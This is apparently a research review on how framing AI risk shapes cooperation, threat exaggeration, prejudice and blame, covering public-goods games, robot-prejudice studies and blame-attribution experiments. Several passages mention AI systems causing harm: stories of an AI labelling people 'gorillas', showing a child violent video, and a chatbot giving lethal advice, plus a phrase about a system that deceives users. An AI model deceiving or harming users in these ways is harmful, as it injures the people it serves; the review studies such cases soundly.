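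With the group description, conflict raised cooperation only slightly overall, but strongly among "prosocial" players, who tend to value other people's earnings as well as their own. Their contributions rose from 33 percent without a rival to 55 percent with one. With the individual description, conflict lowered cooperation from 61 to 31 percent. The two descriptions produced very different results even without a rival (33 and 61 percent), so some of the reversal may come from how the wording affected the peaceful game.

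Weisel and Zultan tested whether the group description worked by making players feel threatened together or by making them think of attacking together. They used a game in which group B could harm group A but A could not harm B. The wording changed behaviour in group A, which faced the threat, but had no significant effect in group B. In a further experiment, players divided ten tokens between themselves and the conflict. They contributed 48 percent to the conflict when the instructions described a threat to the group and 38 percent when the instructions described a threat to the individual.

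Half the groups in that experiment could chat before deciding, and independent judges rated what they talked about. Under both descriptions, groups that talked more about helping their own side contributed more, while talk of harming or beating the rivals made no difference. Groups that talked more about defending the group contributed more when the group seemed to be the target, but less when the individual seemed to be the target.

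Disasters and attacks outside the laboratory show a similar pattern, although the evidence is correlational. Weisel and Zultan cite research in which people who met victims of a cyclone became more generous, while people whose own property it damaged became less generous. Americans rallied behind President Bush after the attacks of September 11, but those with personal ties to the dead were less likely to support him. After mass shootings, charitable giving rises across the United States but falls where the shootings happened.

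"AI may end humanity" describes a threat to the group, while "AI may take your job" describes one to the individual. If people respond as the players in these experiments did, the second warning may lead them to protect themselves, perhaps by retraining or saving, instead of contributing to a common effort. They might still support rules on AI companies, because a worker who fears for her job can vote for a law while giving up almost nothing, whereas the players had to give up money.

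### A rival firm or a bad economy

In most experiments on common enemies, the enemy changes participants' incentives as well as their mood. In *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation and manipulation*, Barclay and Benard (2020) kept the incentives identical and changed only whether the threat was described as social (from a rival with its own aims) or asocial (from nature or circumstance). Their experiment is therefore the closest of these to the choice between describing AI as an invader and describing it as a hazard.

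The experimenters recruited 120 people at the University of Guelph in Canada and put them into 40 groups of three. Each group played 20 rounds of a public goods game, in which players choose how much money to keep and how much to put into a fund that benefits everyone. The players did not know how many rounds there would be. One member of each group held a high rank and received 80 "lab dollars" a round, while the other two received 50. The experimenters later paid each player one Canadian dollar for every three lab dollars in that player's average over all the rounds.

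At the start of each round, a computer drew a threat level between 0 and 100 percent. This was the chance that the group would fail, in which case all three players would lose their earnings from that round and the one before. Every L$1 in the fund lowered that chance by half a percentage point and paid each member L$0.50. If the threat was 40 percent and the group gave L$20 in total, the chance of failure fell to 30 percent.

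Giving was often in a player's own interest, because each L$1 she gave cost her only L$0.50 after her share came back. If she stood to lose L$120 over the two rounds, cutting the risk by half a percentage point was worth L$0.60 to her. But she did better if the other two paid for the protection, and giving made it harder to win or keep the high rank. The high-ranking player lost that rank whenever she kept less money than the other two combined.

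All the players read instructions that described them as co-owners of a business. In half the groups the danger was bankruptcy in an "uncertain economy", and in the other half it was "being out-competed" by rival firms. Fewer than 6 percent of the words differed between the two versions. Neither version had actual rival firms, and the players could not help or harm anyone outside their group.

Players who read about rivals gave 7.36 percentage points more of their money, which is L$3.68 for someone with L$50. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 3 percent of the time. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Players also gave an extra 0.24 percent of their money for each percentage point increase in the likelihood of the danger, so changing a few words had about as much effect as making the danger 31 points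 more likely.

Groups with imaginary rivals also failed less often, in 15 percent of rounds compared with 19 percent for the other groups. The effect size (d = 0.47) is close to what is conventionally called medium, but with only 20 groups in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The wording mattered most when the danger was low. The gap between the two versions shrank by about a tenth of a percentage point for each point of threat, and at the highest threat levels players gave about the same either way. This last pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. Barclay and Benard explain it with the remark "dead is dead", meaning that people who expect to lose everything do not need an enemy to make them act. If that is right, describing AI as an enemy will affect people who think the risk is small but add little for those who already expect a catastrophe.

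The result also has little support from other experiments. In an earlier study by Jordan and colleagues, which Barclay and Benard discuss, people gave more when their group had to contribute a set amount to win a bonus than when there was no target. It made no difference whether competition with another group had set the target. Barclay and Benard suggest that the rival had no effect because the target was precise and known. They also predict that real rivals would have a larger effect than imaginary ones, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

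Even if the effect is real, it supports the developer frame as much as the external-threat frame, because the experiment compared having an adversary with having none. A company that risks other people's lives for profit is a rival with aims of its own, just as an alien mind is, so a campaigner could also use the experiment to justify naming OpenAI or Google as the adversary.

Also, no player had created the danger or profited by increasing it, and money in the fund always made the group safer. The experiment therefore resembled the arrival game, in which everybody helps with defence, more than the builders' game, in which safety requires some players to stop. A closer test of AI governance would let one member of the group earn money by raising the threat and let the others vote to fine her. Researchers could then see whether talk of an outside enemy made the others more or less willing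 to fine her.

### Who exaggerates the threat

Barclay and Benard's game had another stage before players decided what to give. They saw only an announced threat level, not the true one, and each could spend up to L$10 to raise or lower the announcement by 5 percentage points per L$1. If the true threat was 40 percent and one player spent L$4 to raise the announcement, the group saw 60 percent. The true threat stayed at 40 percent, so the spending could change only what the others believed.

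Barclay and Benard had introduced this device in *Who Cries Wolf, and When* (2013), which reports three experiments with students and other people at Cornell and Indiana universities. The experiments used neutral language that did not mention firms or rivals. Players could pay to make the danger look smaller or bigger, and on average they paid to make it look bigger. High-ranking players spent the most. In one of the experiments, the same people played both with a rank they could compete for and with a rank the computer assigned at random.

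| Experiment (2013) | Players | High-ranking player spent per round | Each low-ranking player spent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, rank open to competition | 66 | L$2.00 | L$0.45 |
| Second, rank open to competition | 96 | L$1.85 | L$0.24 |
| Second, rank assigned at random | The same 96 | L$1.33 | L$0.60 |

Exaggerating the threat paid off for the high-ranking player. In the first experiment, she spent L$2.00, which raised the announced threat by 10 points, and the other two players each gave about L$1.55 more in response. Their contributions went into a fund that benefited her and left them with less to spend on competing for her position. Competition for rank also made the groups less safe. They failed in 24 percent of rounds when players could compete for rank and in 15 percent when rank was random.

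Barclay and Benard gave several reasons for rejecting the idea that high-ranking players lied for their groups' own good, to get them to protect themselves. Groups did not earn significantly more when their members spent more on exaggeration, even after allowing for the failures it might have prevented. A high-ranking player who wanted to help could have put the same money into the fund. And the players who exaggerated most tended to contribute least.

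In a third experiment, with 108 people, some high-ranking players could also divide the fund as they liked. On average, they contributed 37 percent of it and took 57 percent, which made the distribution less fair. But they contributed more than high-ranking players without this power, and their groups failed less often. Players of both ranks spent less on exaggeration under this arrangement, although high-ranking players still spent more than low-ranking ones.

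In the 2020 experiment, high-ranking players exaggerated more than low-ranking ones, by 0.64 percent of their money, when the instructions described rival firms. When the instructions described a bad economy, the difference was not significant. The evidence that the gap depended on the description is borderline, but the pattern fits the common suspicion that leaders exaggerate foreign enemies more readily than droughts.

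### What this implies about AI executives who warn of danger

The chief executive of a leading AI company is in much the same position as the high-ranking players in these games. The executive has more resources than other people, and competitors are trying to take that position away. The experiments therefore give some reason to be suspicious when an executive warns of a threat, especially when the warning is that a rival, such as a foreign laboratory, will win unless the government helps. The executive could gain from such a warning as the high-ranking players did, by getting others to pay for the defence and leaving them less able to compete.

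In the game, exaggeration never led the group to take away the high-ranking player's money or make her follow a rule. An AI executive's warning is different if it leads to audits and liability for the executive's own company. Whether the warning is self-serving depends a good deal on the remedy that comes with it. A licensing system that only large companies can afford might protect an incumbent, whereas strict liability for the largest models would cost the incumbent most. The players who exaggerated most gave least, so it also helps to know what the person raising the alarm has agreed to give up.

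A danger can be large even when people have a motive to exaggerate it. In the 2013 experiment with 66 people, the true threat averaged about 50 percent, and the three players' combined spending raised the announced threat by roughly 15 points. Someone who believed every announcement would have been wrong by about 15 points on average, compared with about 50 for someone who dismissed them all as self-interested and assumed no danger. The sensible response was to discount the announcement somewhat and still contribute.

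The players also paid to raise the threat without knowing what it was, so they were not hiding something they knew. AI executives know more about their systems than the public does, although they do not know how likely a catastrophe is. Their extra knowledge could make their exaggerations harder to detect or their warnings more informative, but the experiments do not show which. They also provide no evidence about warnings from people such as Hinton and Yudkowsky, who do not run AI companies.

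Barclay and Benard add two limits. Repeated false alarms probably make audiences sceptical, as when a union notices that managers predict bankruptcy only during wage negotiations. In their game, a player who helped the group also weakened her own hold on the high rank, as a dictator might by sharing money with possible rivals. A leader in a democracy may gain support by helping, and Barclay and Benard had not tested whether leaders exaggerate threats as much in that case.

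### Not knowing how much is enough

Players in most of these games knew what their contributions would achieve, but nobody knows how much caution would prevent an AI disaster, or at what level of capability the danger becomes severe. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They had groups of ten contribute towards preventing a catastrophe that would strike if the total fell below a threshold. Most groups gave enough when they knew the threshold, but groups almost always fell short when they knew only that it lay somewhere in a wide range. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity made little difference.

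A known threshold turns the problem into something like a stag hunt. If the group needs exactly 150 and the others are giving 135, a player who withholds her 15 brings on the catastrophe for everyone, including herself. If the threshold might be anywhere between 100 and 200, withholding 15 only makes the catastrophe somewhat more likely, and she may decide to take the chance, as may each of the others.

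Framing AI as an external threat makes the potential loss seem larger but does not show where the threshold is. A company deciding whether to train a somewhat larger model can reason that this model is unlikely to be the one that crosses the threshold, and its competitors can reason the same way. A binding limit with a penalty for exceeding it would give each company a reason to hold back even while scientists remained uncertain about where the danger begins.

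## Experiments in which robots or AI are the outside group

In the games described so far, the threat came from other people, imaginary firms or bad luck. Psychologists have also studied how people react when the outsiders are machines, which is closer to the alien comparison. Their experiments mainly test one claim used to support the external-threat frame, that a shared outsider makes people think of themselves as humans first.

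### Six studies of robots and prejudice

The best-known test is *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020). The paper proposes that robots make the differences between people look small, since even people with different beliefs, such as Christians and Muslims, are all flesh and blood. Thinking about robots should therefore increase "panhumanism", a feeling of closeness to all other humans, and so reduce prejudice, as the common ingroup identity model predicts. The paper reports 3,312 participants in six studies, although the samples it lists add up to 3,022.

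In Study 1, researchers surveyed 181 people. Those who were more anxious about robots showed slightly less prejudice against immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.25. The researchers then checked whether age, sex or conservatism explained this, after subtracting each person's average answer because some people give high ratings to everything. But this subtraction can itself create a negative relationship. Suppose two people both rate their anxiety about each of four human groups at 3 out of 7, but one rates robots at 7 and the other at 3. If the average covers these five ratings, the first person's score for each human group becomes −0.8 and the second person's becomes 0. The person who fears robots then looks more tolerant, although both gave the same answers about people.

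In the Study 2 experiment, participants read either "Robots: Here to Stay?", about robots taking more and more human jobs, or "Robots: Just a Fad?", which described rising automation as largely a myth. The analysis covered 323 people. Those who read the first text reported anxiety about fewer of the four human groups (12 percent on average, compared with 17 percent) and refused to live near fewer of them (0.38 groups, compared with 0.59). They also scored slightly lower on a scale of hostility to immigrants (3.17 out of 7, compared with 3.40).

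These effects are small, with d between 0.19 and 0.22, and the evidence for them is weak. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the articles had no effect, was .044 for anxiety, .048 for neighbours and .09 for hostility to immigrants. The first two are only just below the usual threshold of .05, and none of the three would meet the threshold of about .017 set by a strict correction for testing three outcomes.

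The comparison also lacked a neutral article, so reading about robots could have made people more tolerant, or reading that robots were a fad could have made them less so. The researchers dropped 75 people who failed questions about what they had read. If the two articles confused different kinds of reader, the people left in each group may have differed in more than the article they read, despite random assignment. With p-values so close to .05, even a slight imbalance could affect whether the results were statistically significant.

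Jackson and colleagues avoided several of these problems in Study 3, which they preregistered by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. They asked 599 people how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of a different race, religion or sexual orientation, as their child's spouse, their manager, a politician, their surgeon or their country's military commander. Half the participants also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" in each role. These participants rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

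This is much stronger statistical evidence, but the result may partly reflect how people use a rating scale. Someone who gives a robot son-in-law 5 points might raise an immigrant's score from 60 to 70 to mark the difference, without feeling any closer to immigrants.

Study 4, also preregistered, measured how people allocated money instead of using ratings. The researchers asked 729 people to imagine being the treasurer of a future community with $3,000 for bonuses. Each participant saw photographs and job titles of 30 members, one at a time, and gave each between $0 and $200. In the control condition, the members were ten White, ten Black and ten Asian people. In the other condition, the researchers added ten robots and showed each participant a random 30 of the 40 members. They told participants that the robots lived and worked beside the humans with relatively equal status. The table shows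 how much less minority members received than White members.

| Participants and minority members | Gap without robots | Gap with robots | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, Black members | $4.67 | $1.29 | $3.37 (p = .02) |
| All participants, Asian members | $2.58 | $1.18 | $1.40 (p = .32) |
| White participants, Black and Asian members | $4.37 | $1.50 | $2.87 (p = .04) |

The robots clearly reduced the gap only for Black members and in an unplanned analysis of White participants. Even the largest gap was less than 5 percent of the $100 average bonus. The money was imaginary and came from a community budget, so treating people equally cost the participants nothing.

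These robots were colleagues, so if their presence did reduce discrimination, people may need only a strange kind of mind for comparison, not an enemy. Jackson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Studies 3 and 4, which did not present robots as a threat. That would weaken the case for describing AI as hostile, since a warning could stress how unlike us AI is without calling it an enemy.

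### Testing whether people felt more human

The last two studies tested panhumanism as the explanation. In Study 5, 583 people wrote a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, a time when they had been very anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted 12 human groups, including Muslims, immigrants and right-wing extremists, into a box with themselves or a separate box. On average, people who had written about robots put one more group in their own box than the others did, but they were no less prejudiced on any of the three measures.

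The researchers still reported that robots reduced prejudice indirectly. They multiplied the essay's effect on panhumanism (one more group) by the relationship between panhumanism and prejudice (0.12 points less anxiety about other groups for each group added). The first number comes from random assignment, but the second is a correlation, which could arise because tolerant people put more groups in their own box. The indirect effect therefore doesn't show that thinking about robots made anyone less prejudiced. Jackson and colleagues suspected that the missing effect on prejudice was due to chance or to the unusual sorting task distracting participants.

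They found the full pattern in Study 6, with 607 people and a simpler measure. Participants chose one of six pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, with one circle labelled "You" and the other "Humanity". Those who had read about robots chose pairs that overlapped more, by about two-thirds of a step, and rated other human groups 5.2 points higher out of 100. The effects did not differ significantly between White, Black and Hispanic participants. However, the text about robots also asked its readers to "consider how you might feel about other humans", so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

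Jackson and colleagues estimated a small average effect across their studies (d = 0.26). No independent team appears to have published a replication.

### Automation and hostility to immigrants

Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), which reports 12 studies with 31,581 people. Seven of the studies used existing surveys from the United States and Europe, conducted between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation did more harm to workers also tended to view immigrants more negatively. This held after accounting for political ideology and worries about other threats to jobs, such as inflation and companies moving work abroad. For judging whether people who fear machines are more or less prejudiced, these surveys deserve more weight than a single sample of 181.

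Four further studies, some of them experiments, linked concern about automation to support for restricting immigration. The link was partly explained by competition for jobs and public money, and partly by a feeling that immigrants threatened the group's values and identity. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes the final experiment, in which participants decided what percentage of each group of workers a company should lay off to cut costs. They laid off a larger share of immigrants when the company was automating jobs than when it was restructuring departments. The scenario made workers compete for the remaining jobs, whereas the treasurers in the robot experiment had enough money to give everyone the same bonus.

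Other research found no effect in either direction. In three studies, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about the jobs that automation was likely to destroy, and their views on immigration and trade did not change, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

### Robots as a group or as an economic change

Jackson and colleagues also had evidence that automation could increase prejudice. In their data from 37 nations, prejudice rose more over 42 years in the countries that automated fastest, partly because unemployment rose. They suggested that the effect depends on how people think of the machines. People who picture humanoid robots in a factory may see a separate, nonhuman group and feel closer to other humans. People who think of self-checkout tills may see only an economic change that leaves them competing with each other. The Institute for the Future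 of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* summarizes this as a contrast between the concrete risk of being replaced by a robot and an abstract process that slowly removes jobs.

They also suggested that job losses might reduce prejudice only if people know that robots are the cause, since people who don't know may blame foreigners. *Misattributed blame*, a study of attitudes to globalization, likewise argues that workers often blame trade and immigration for harm caused by technology. But Zhang gave people this information and they did not change their minds, so knowing the cause is probably not enough.

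The two research teams also measured different attitudes. A person can welcome an immigrant as a son-in-law and still want fewer immigrants competing for work. In Study 2, thinking about robots had its weakest effect on the scale closest to immigration politics, which included statements such as "immigrants have been pushing too fast for recognition". Weisel and Zultan's distinction between threats to a group and threats to an individual may also matter here.

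If the explanation about concrete robots is right, the external-threat frame should unite people better than a warning about unemployment, because it presents AI as a separate kind of being. However, Jackson and colleagues offered that explanation as a question for future research. Gray and Waytz, who had worked on opposite sides, later wrote a handbook chapter with Yam and other colleagues. *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* says the threat of replacement could lead to greater division, greater cooperation or very little change, and does not choose between them.

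### AI as the outsider

Later research has moved from factory robots to AI, with mixed results. In *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, Wang and Peng (2023) surveyed several samples, mostly in China. In the first, of 806 people, those with more hands-on experience of AI identified more with humanity relative to their own country (a correlation of 0.30). In another, of 981, people who expected AI to replace almost all jobs also scored somewhat higher. The score subtracts attachment to China from attachment to humanity, so a high score could reflect weaker attachment to China. Because people were not assigned to use or fear AI, these results cannot show that AI caused the difference.

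Wang and Peng also mention unpublished data on a real threat to everyone, the Covid-19 pandemic. In these samples, Chinese respondents' identification with their country averaged 37.9 in January 2020 and 41.4 that June, while their identification with humanity did not change significantly. People might react differently to an AI that seems to have aims of its own, which a virus lacks, but the result is a reason not to assume that a global threat makes people identify more with humanity.

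Machines can also make people seem less human. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, showed 195 people a video of the same robot either dancing or running an obstacle course. Those who watched it dance attributed more of a mind to it and were somewhat more willing to support harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Kim and McGill suggest that people who see a machine as partly human start to judge humans by a similar standard.

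A later experiment, with 451 people, tested a stranger robot that could see X-rays, infrared and ultraviolet light. The dancing robot made humans seem less human when it had ordinary abilities, but more human when it had these extreme ones. This fits the idea that an alien machine reminds people what they have in common, while a friendly, humanlike one does not. But strangeness alone was not enough, because the extreme abilities had no such benefit when the robot ran the obstacle course.

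People may also see some machines as on their own side. *Our Robots, Our Team* describes earlier experiments with teams of humans and robots. People favoured their own team's robots over the other team's, but by less than they favoured human teammates over human opponents. If people think about AI in the same way, Americans could see an American model as an ally against a Chinese one, and the warning about a common outsider would no longer be persuasive.

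In some of the most recent experiments, AI is a go-between rather than the outside group. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) concerns chatbots that present immigrants and natives as sharing an identity. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk to chatbots representing the opposing political party. Across five preregistered studies with 3,960 people, these conversations made participants warmer towards their opponents, although the effect partly faded. AI can therefore bring people together without frightening them, but these studies did not test the effect of a common enemy.

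### Prejudice is not regulation

Jackson and colleagues measured prejudice, closeness to other people and how participants divided imaginary pay. They did not ask whether the firms that build robots should need licences, submit to audits or pay for harm. The 12 groups in Study 5 did not include executives or engineers, so we can't tell whether thinking about robots also made participants feel closer to the people who make them.

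Some experiments on machines do measure support for restrictions. Gray and colleagues cite research in which people felt more threatened and supported robotics research less after learning about humanlike robots that could outperform humans. Cutting research funding would affect developers but would not make them responsible for what they sell.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans about a fictional assistant called Corion. In three of the experiments, some participants read that Corion could turn itself on, choose its own goals and act independently, while others read that it could not. Participants who read about the independent version thought AI in general was more harmful in all three experiments, but they were not significantly more likely to support bans on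 advanced AI in any of them.

In these experiments, describing AI as independent increased fear of AI but did not detectably increase support for bans, although the two were strongly correlated. The increase in fear was small, about d = 0.1 in the largest experiment, which had 1,451 people. Even if the correlation of 0.58 arose entirely because fear causes support for bans, that support would have risen by only about d = 0.06, too little for an experiment of that size to detect reliably. The experiments could therefore have missed a small effect on support for bans, though their results count against a large one.

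Corion was also a poor stand-in for an invader, because every participant read that its boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. People who read about the independent version became both more afraid of AI and more concerned about how humans treat it. The bans were an imperfect measure of governance too, since they covered developments such as AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI. Someone could oppose those bans and still want a company to pay for the damage its products cause.

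## Experiments on who is blamed when AI does harm

In 2020 Stanford Medical Center gave early Covid-19 vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, although some administrators and remote workers were selected. The hospital's leaders apologized and blamed "very complex algorithms", and some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, begins with this episode and tests whether people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and the humans behind it less.

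Blaming an algorithm helps an organization only if people then blame the organization less. The case against framing AI as an external threat depends on the same assumption. Psychologists have tested it with stories about accidents and misdeeds, and the results depend a good deal on how they measure blame and which humans they ask participants to judge.

### Sharing out 100 percent of the responsibility

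Joo ran three studies in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In Study 1, 180 people each read three of five stories inspired by real incidents. In one story, an AI called Mia sorted a man's pictures in Google Photos and labelled his African American friends "gorillas". In the others, an AI showed violent videos to children, discriminated against disabled people, put high-status staff first in line for vaccines, or censored important news.

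Participants rated the AI's mind from 1 to 7 on agency (awareness, planning and intentional decisions) and experience (emotions and personality). They saw little mind in these systems, with average ratings of 2.5 for agency and 1.6 for experience. They then divided up the responsibility, on average giving the programmers 40 percent, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8.

For each extra point of mind people saw in the AI, they gave it 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and gave the company 3.0 points less. The shares of the programmers and the government did not change significantly. Since the shares had to add up to 100, any gain for the AI had to come from these three parties. If they had lost responsibility in proportion to their average shares, the company would have lost only about 1.4 points (3.8 × 35/92).

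This is still a correlation. People who readily see minds in machines may differ from others in ways that also affect their view of companies, such as how much they trust big business.

Joo's report of Study 1 also contains a mistake in a further analysis that separated agency from experience. For the AI's share of responsibility, the coefficient for experience is 4.09 (standard error 0.65, 95 percent confidence interval 2.82 to 5.36). Joo prints the same figures for the company's share and says that people who saw more experience in the AI held the company more responsible. But the simple correlation between experience and the company's share is −0.23, and a higher combined mind score also goes with a smaller share for the company. The repeated figures are almost certainly a copying error, and the true coefficient is presumably negative. The t-value beside them is also wrong, since 4.09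 divided by 0.65 is 6.3, not the printed 2.18. The main result for the company, the fall of 3.0 points, comes from a separate analysis and does not depend on these numbers.

### An AI with a dog and a favourite film

In Study 2, Joo varied the description of the AI to test whether seeing a mind in it causes people to shift blame. Some participants read about Tay, an AI that ranked medical workers for vaccination and was described as "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked hiking and coffee, had a dog, and loved Star Wars. Others read about an unnamed program that did the same job. A second story, about censored news, also came in two versions. Because of a technical error, many of the 163 participants saw only one story, which left 216 sets of ratings. This time, participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7.

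In Study 3, 101 participants again divided 100 percent of the blame. They read about a company called Videy, whose AI showed a three-year-old a cartoon of a woman bleeding in the machinery of an escalator. In one version the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. Joo also described a programmer, Hana, and a team at Videy that managed the AI.

| Party | Study 2, plain AI (1–7) | Study 2, humanlike AI (1–7) | Study 3, plain AI (share) | Study 3, humanlike AI (share) |
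|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| AI management team | – | – | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |

In Study 2, the human description made people blame the AI more (p = .02), but they did not blame anybody else less. Their blame rating for the company rose by 0.4 points, which could be chance (p = .08), with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83. This interval is evidence against any fall large enough to matter, at least in these two stories.

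In Study 3, the company's share of the blame fell by 6.3 points. Joo presents this as partial support for the idea that an AI with a mind can serve as a scapegoat, but the support is weak. The p-value of .045 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researcher expected. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about .09. A one-tailed test is reasonable if the researcher predicted the result, but Joo had predicted only that some human party would lose blame, without saying which of the four. Joo had also planned the sample size to detect an effect of d = 0.5, and the effect on the company was smaller, at 0.34.

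The loss looks smaller if we count everyone who built or ran the AI. The share assigned to Videy's management team hardly changed, and the programmer's share rose. Together, the company, its management team and the programmer received 83 percent of the responsibility when the AI was a plain algorithm and 79 percent when it was Tony.

Joo warns that the findings are sensitive to how blame is measured, and notes a similar inconsistency between shares of blame and separate ratings in earlier research by Dong and Bocian. Dong and Bocian found that people hold an AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. If that is right, executives may sincerely believe their AI is at fault while the public still blames the executives.

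The studies show what happens when an AI seems more like a person, not when it seems strange and dangerous. Neither Tay nor Tony is much like an alien, and participants in Study 2 felt no more threatened by the AI with a dog than by the plain program.

### Users and builders

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. A group of French artists called Obvious had selected, printed and marketed it, apparently using code that a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online. Obvious kept all the money. Christie's said the picture was "not the product of a human mind". *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used the case to study how people share out credit and responsibility.

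They asked about four human roles: a technologist who writes the learning algorithm, a crowd that supplies the pictures it learns from, an artist who trains it on those pictures, and a curator who picks the final work and takes it to auction. In a first, correlational study, people who saw the AI as more humanlike held it more responsible. They also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, and held the artist no less responsible, which could not happen if the total amount of blame were fixed.

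Epstein and colleagues then ran an experiment with about 320 people. Some read about an AI that an artist used as a tool, and others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. Those who read about the AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less (p = .0004), but they also held the technologist more responsible (p = .0008). When dividing $400,000 among the humans, they likewise assigned a smaller share to the artist and a larger share to the technologist. Whether the money was an award for a successful sale or a fine for breaking copyright law made no significant difference.

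So describing the AI as an agent shifted some of the blame towards the person who had built the algorithm. This makes sense if people think that a tool's results depend on its user, while an independent system's results depend on whoever designed it to be independent. The same reasoning would lead them to blame OpenAI more than its customers for what an autonomous system does. However, OpenAI both writes learning algorithms, as the technologist did, and trains the models, as the artist did. The experiment therefore does not show whether the total blame placed on OpenAI would go up or down.

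Research on self-driving cars more clearly supports the idea that autonomy shifts blame to the manufacturer. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) describe a 2016 study by Li and colleagues in which people read about accidents involving either a self-driving car or an ordinary one. Participants blamed the self-driving car more than the ordinary one, but blame increased most for the manufacturer and the government. Joo cites research by Bennett and colleagues linking greater vehicle autonomy with more blame for such parties.

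When an ordinary car causes harm, the driver is the obvious person to blame. When a driverless car does, people have to look further back, to those who made the car or allowed it on the road. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the position of people like the driver a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb outrage for the failures of a system they barely control. A chatbot that gives lethal advice is like a driverless car in that there is no such person to blame.

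An experiment by Gill, cited by Epstein and colleagues, points the other way. People thought it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so, because they assigned responsibility to the car. People may therefore blame the manufacturer of a self-driving car more than the maker of an ordinary car, and still judge the harm less severely.

### Robots at work

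Most experiments on blaming robots left out the developer. Participants judged the person beside the machine instead. The results can therefore show whether the total blame is fixed, with more for the robot meaning less for the person, but not whether a developer escapes blame.

Dawtry and Callan had 145 participants each read eight of 24 short accounts of accidents at work. Each account had two versions, which differed only in what the equipment was called. In one account, a metal rod on a production line impaled a car worker in the shoulder while either an "autonomous fabrication robot" or a "fabrication machine" was moving it. On a 7-point scale, participants blamed robots 0.29 points more than machines, and they also attributed more agency to the robots.

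Participants blamed the manager in charge of safety about equally in both cases, with a difference of 0.03 points (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). If the manager had lost as much blame as the robot gained, the manager's rating would have fallen by 0.29 points, which is far outside that range. In a later experiment about a military robot involved in a civilian's death, people blamed a sophisticated robot more than a simple one, but again blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about equally.

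The psychologists Furlough, Stokes and Gillan found a larger change in 2019, when they asked 164 people to allocate blame among a human, a robot and the surroundings. The stories included a heart operation on a wobbling table and a late shipment from a car-parts warehouse, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Rage Against the Machines*. Participants blamed human-controlled robots hardly more than they blamed the surroundings, but they blamed autonomous robots almost as much as they blamed the human. Shipman's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* makes the stronger claim that participants usually blamed the autonomous robot. In these stories, though, autonomy also changed the human's job from operating the robot to watching it. Someone who only watches has done less, so it is reasonable to blame her less, whatever one thinks about robot minds.

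In the experiments so far, people generally blamed a machine more if it seemed to have more of a mind. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) found an exception. In the study, 48 Japanese people in their twenties played a game for money with a human, a robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, both players chose either "I want more" or "I will give it over to my partner". If only one player asked for more, that player earned 100 yen and the one who gave way earned 20. If both asked for more, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither earned anything.

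The researchers had told participants, falsely, that earlier players earned 500 yen on average. The partner's choices were in random order, and every participant earned less than 500 yen. The researchers then asked participants how responsible they and their partner each were for the disappointing result. Participants who saw more agency in the robot held it less responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of −0.43), while those who saw more feeling in it held it more responsible (0.34). Neither correlation was significant for the computer.

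Kawai and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to believe that an intelligent robot had caused the failure. In Joo's stories the AI had clearly done wrong, whereas in the game it was unclear whose choices were at fault. If this explanation is right, warning people that AI is vastly more intelligent than they are could lead them to blame the user when something goes wrong and the cause is uncertain. But the sample was small, and the evidence is only correlational. The participants knew that Osaka University had developed the robot's AI and that the robot's winnings would pay for its development, but they had no way to hold the university responsible in their answers.

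### Saying who did it

The external-threat frame also affects grammar. "A company built a system that deceives its users" has a company as its subject, while "a deceptive system has arrived" mentions no company. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky studied a similar difference in descriptions of human accidents. They compared agentive wording, in which a person acts on an object ("she ignited the napkin"), with non-agentive wording, which leaves the person out ("the napkin ignited").

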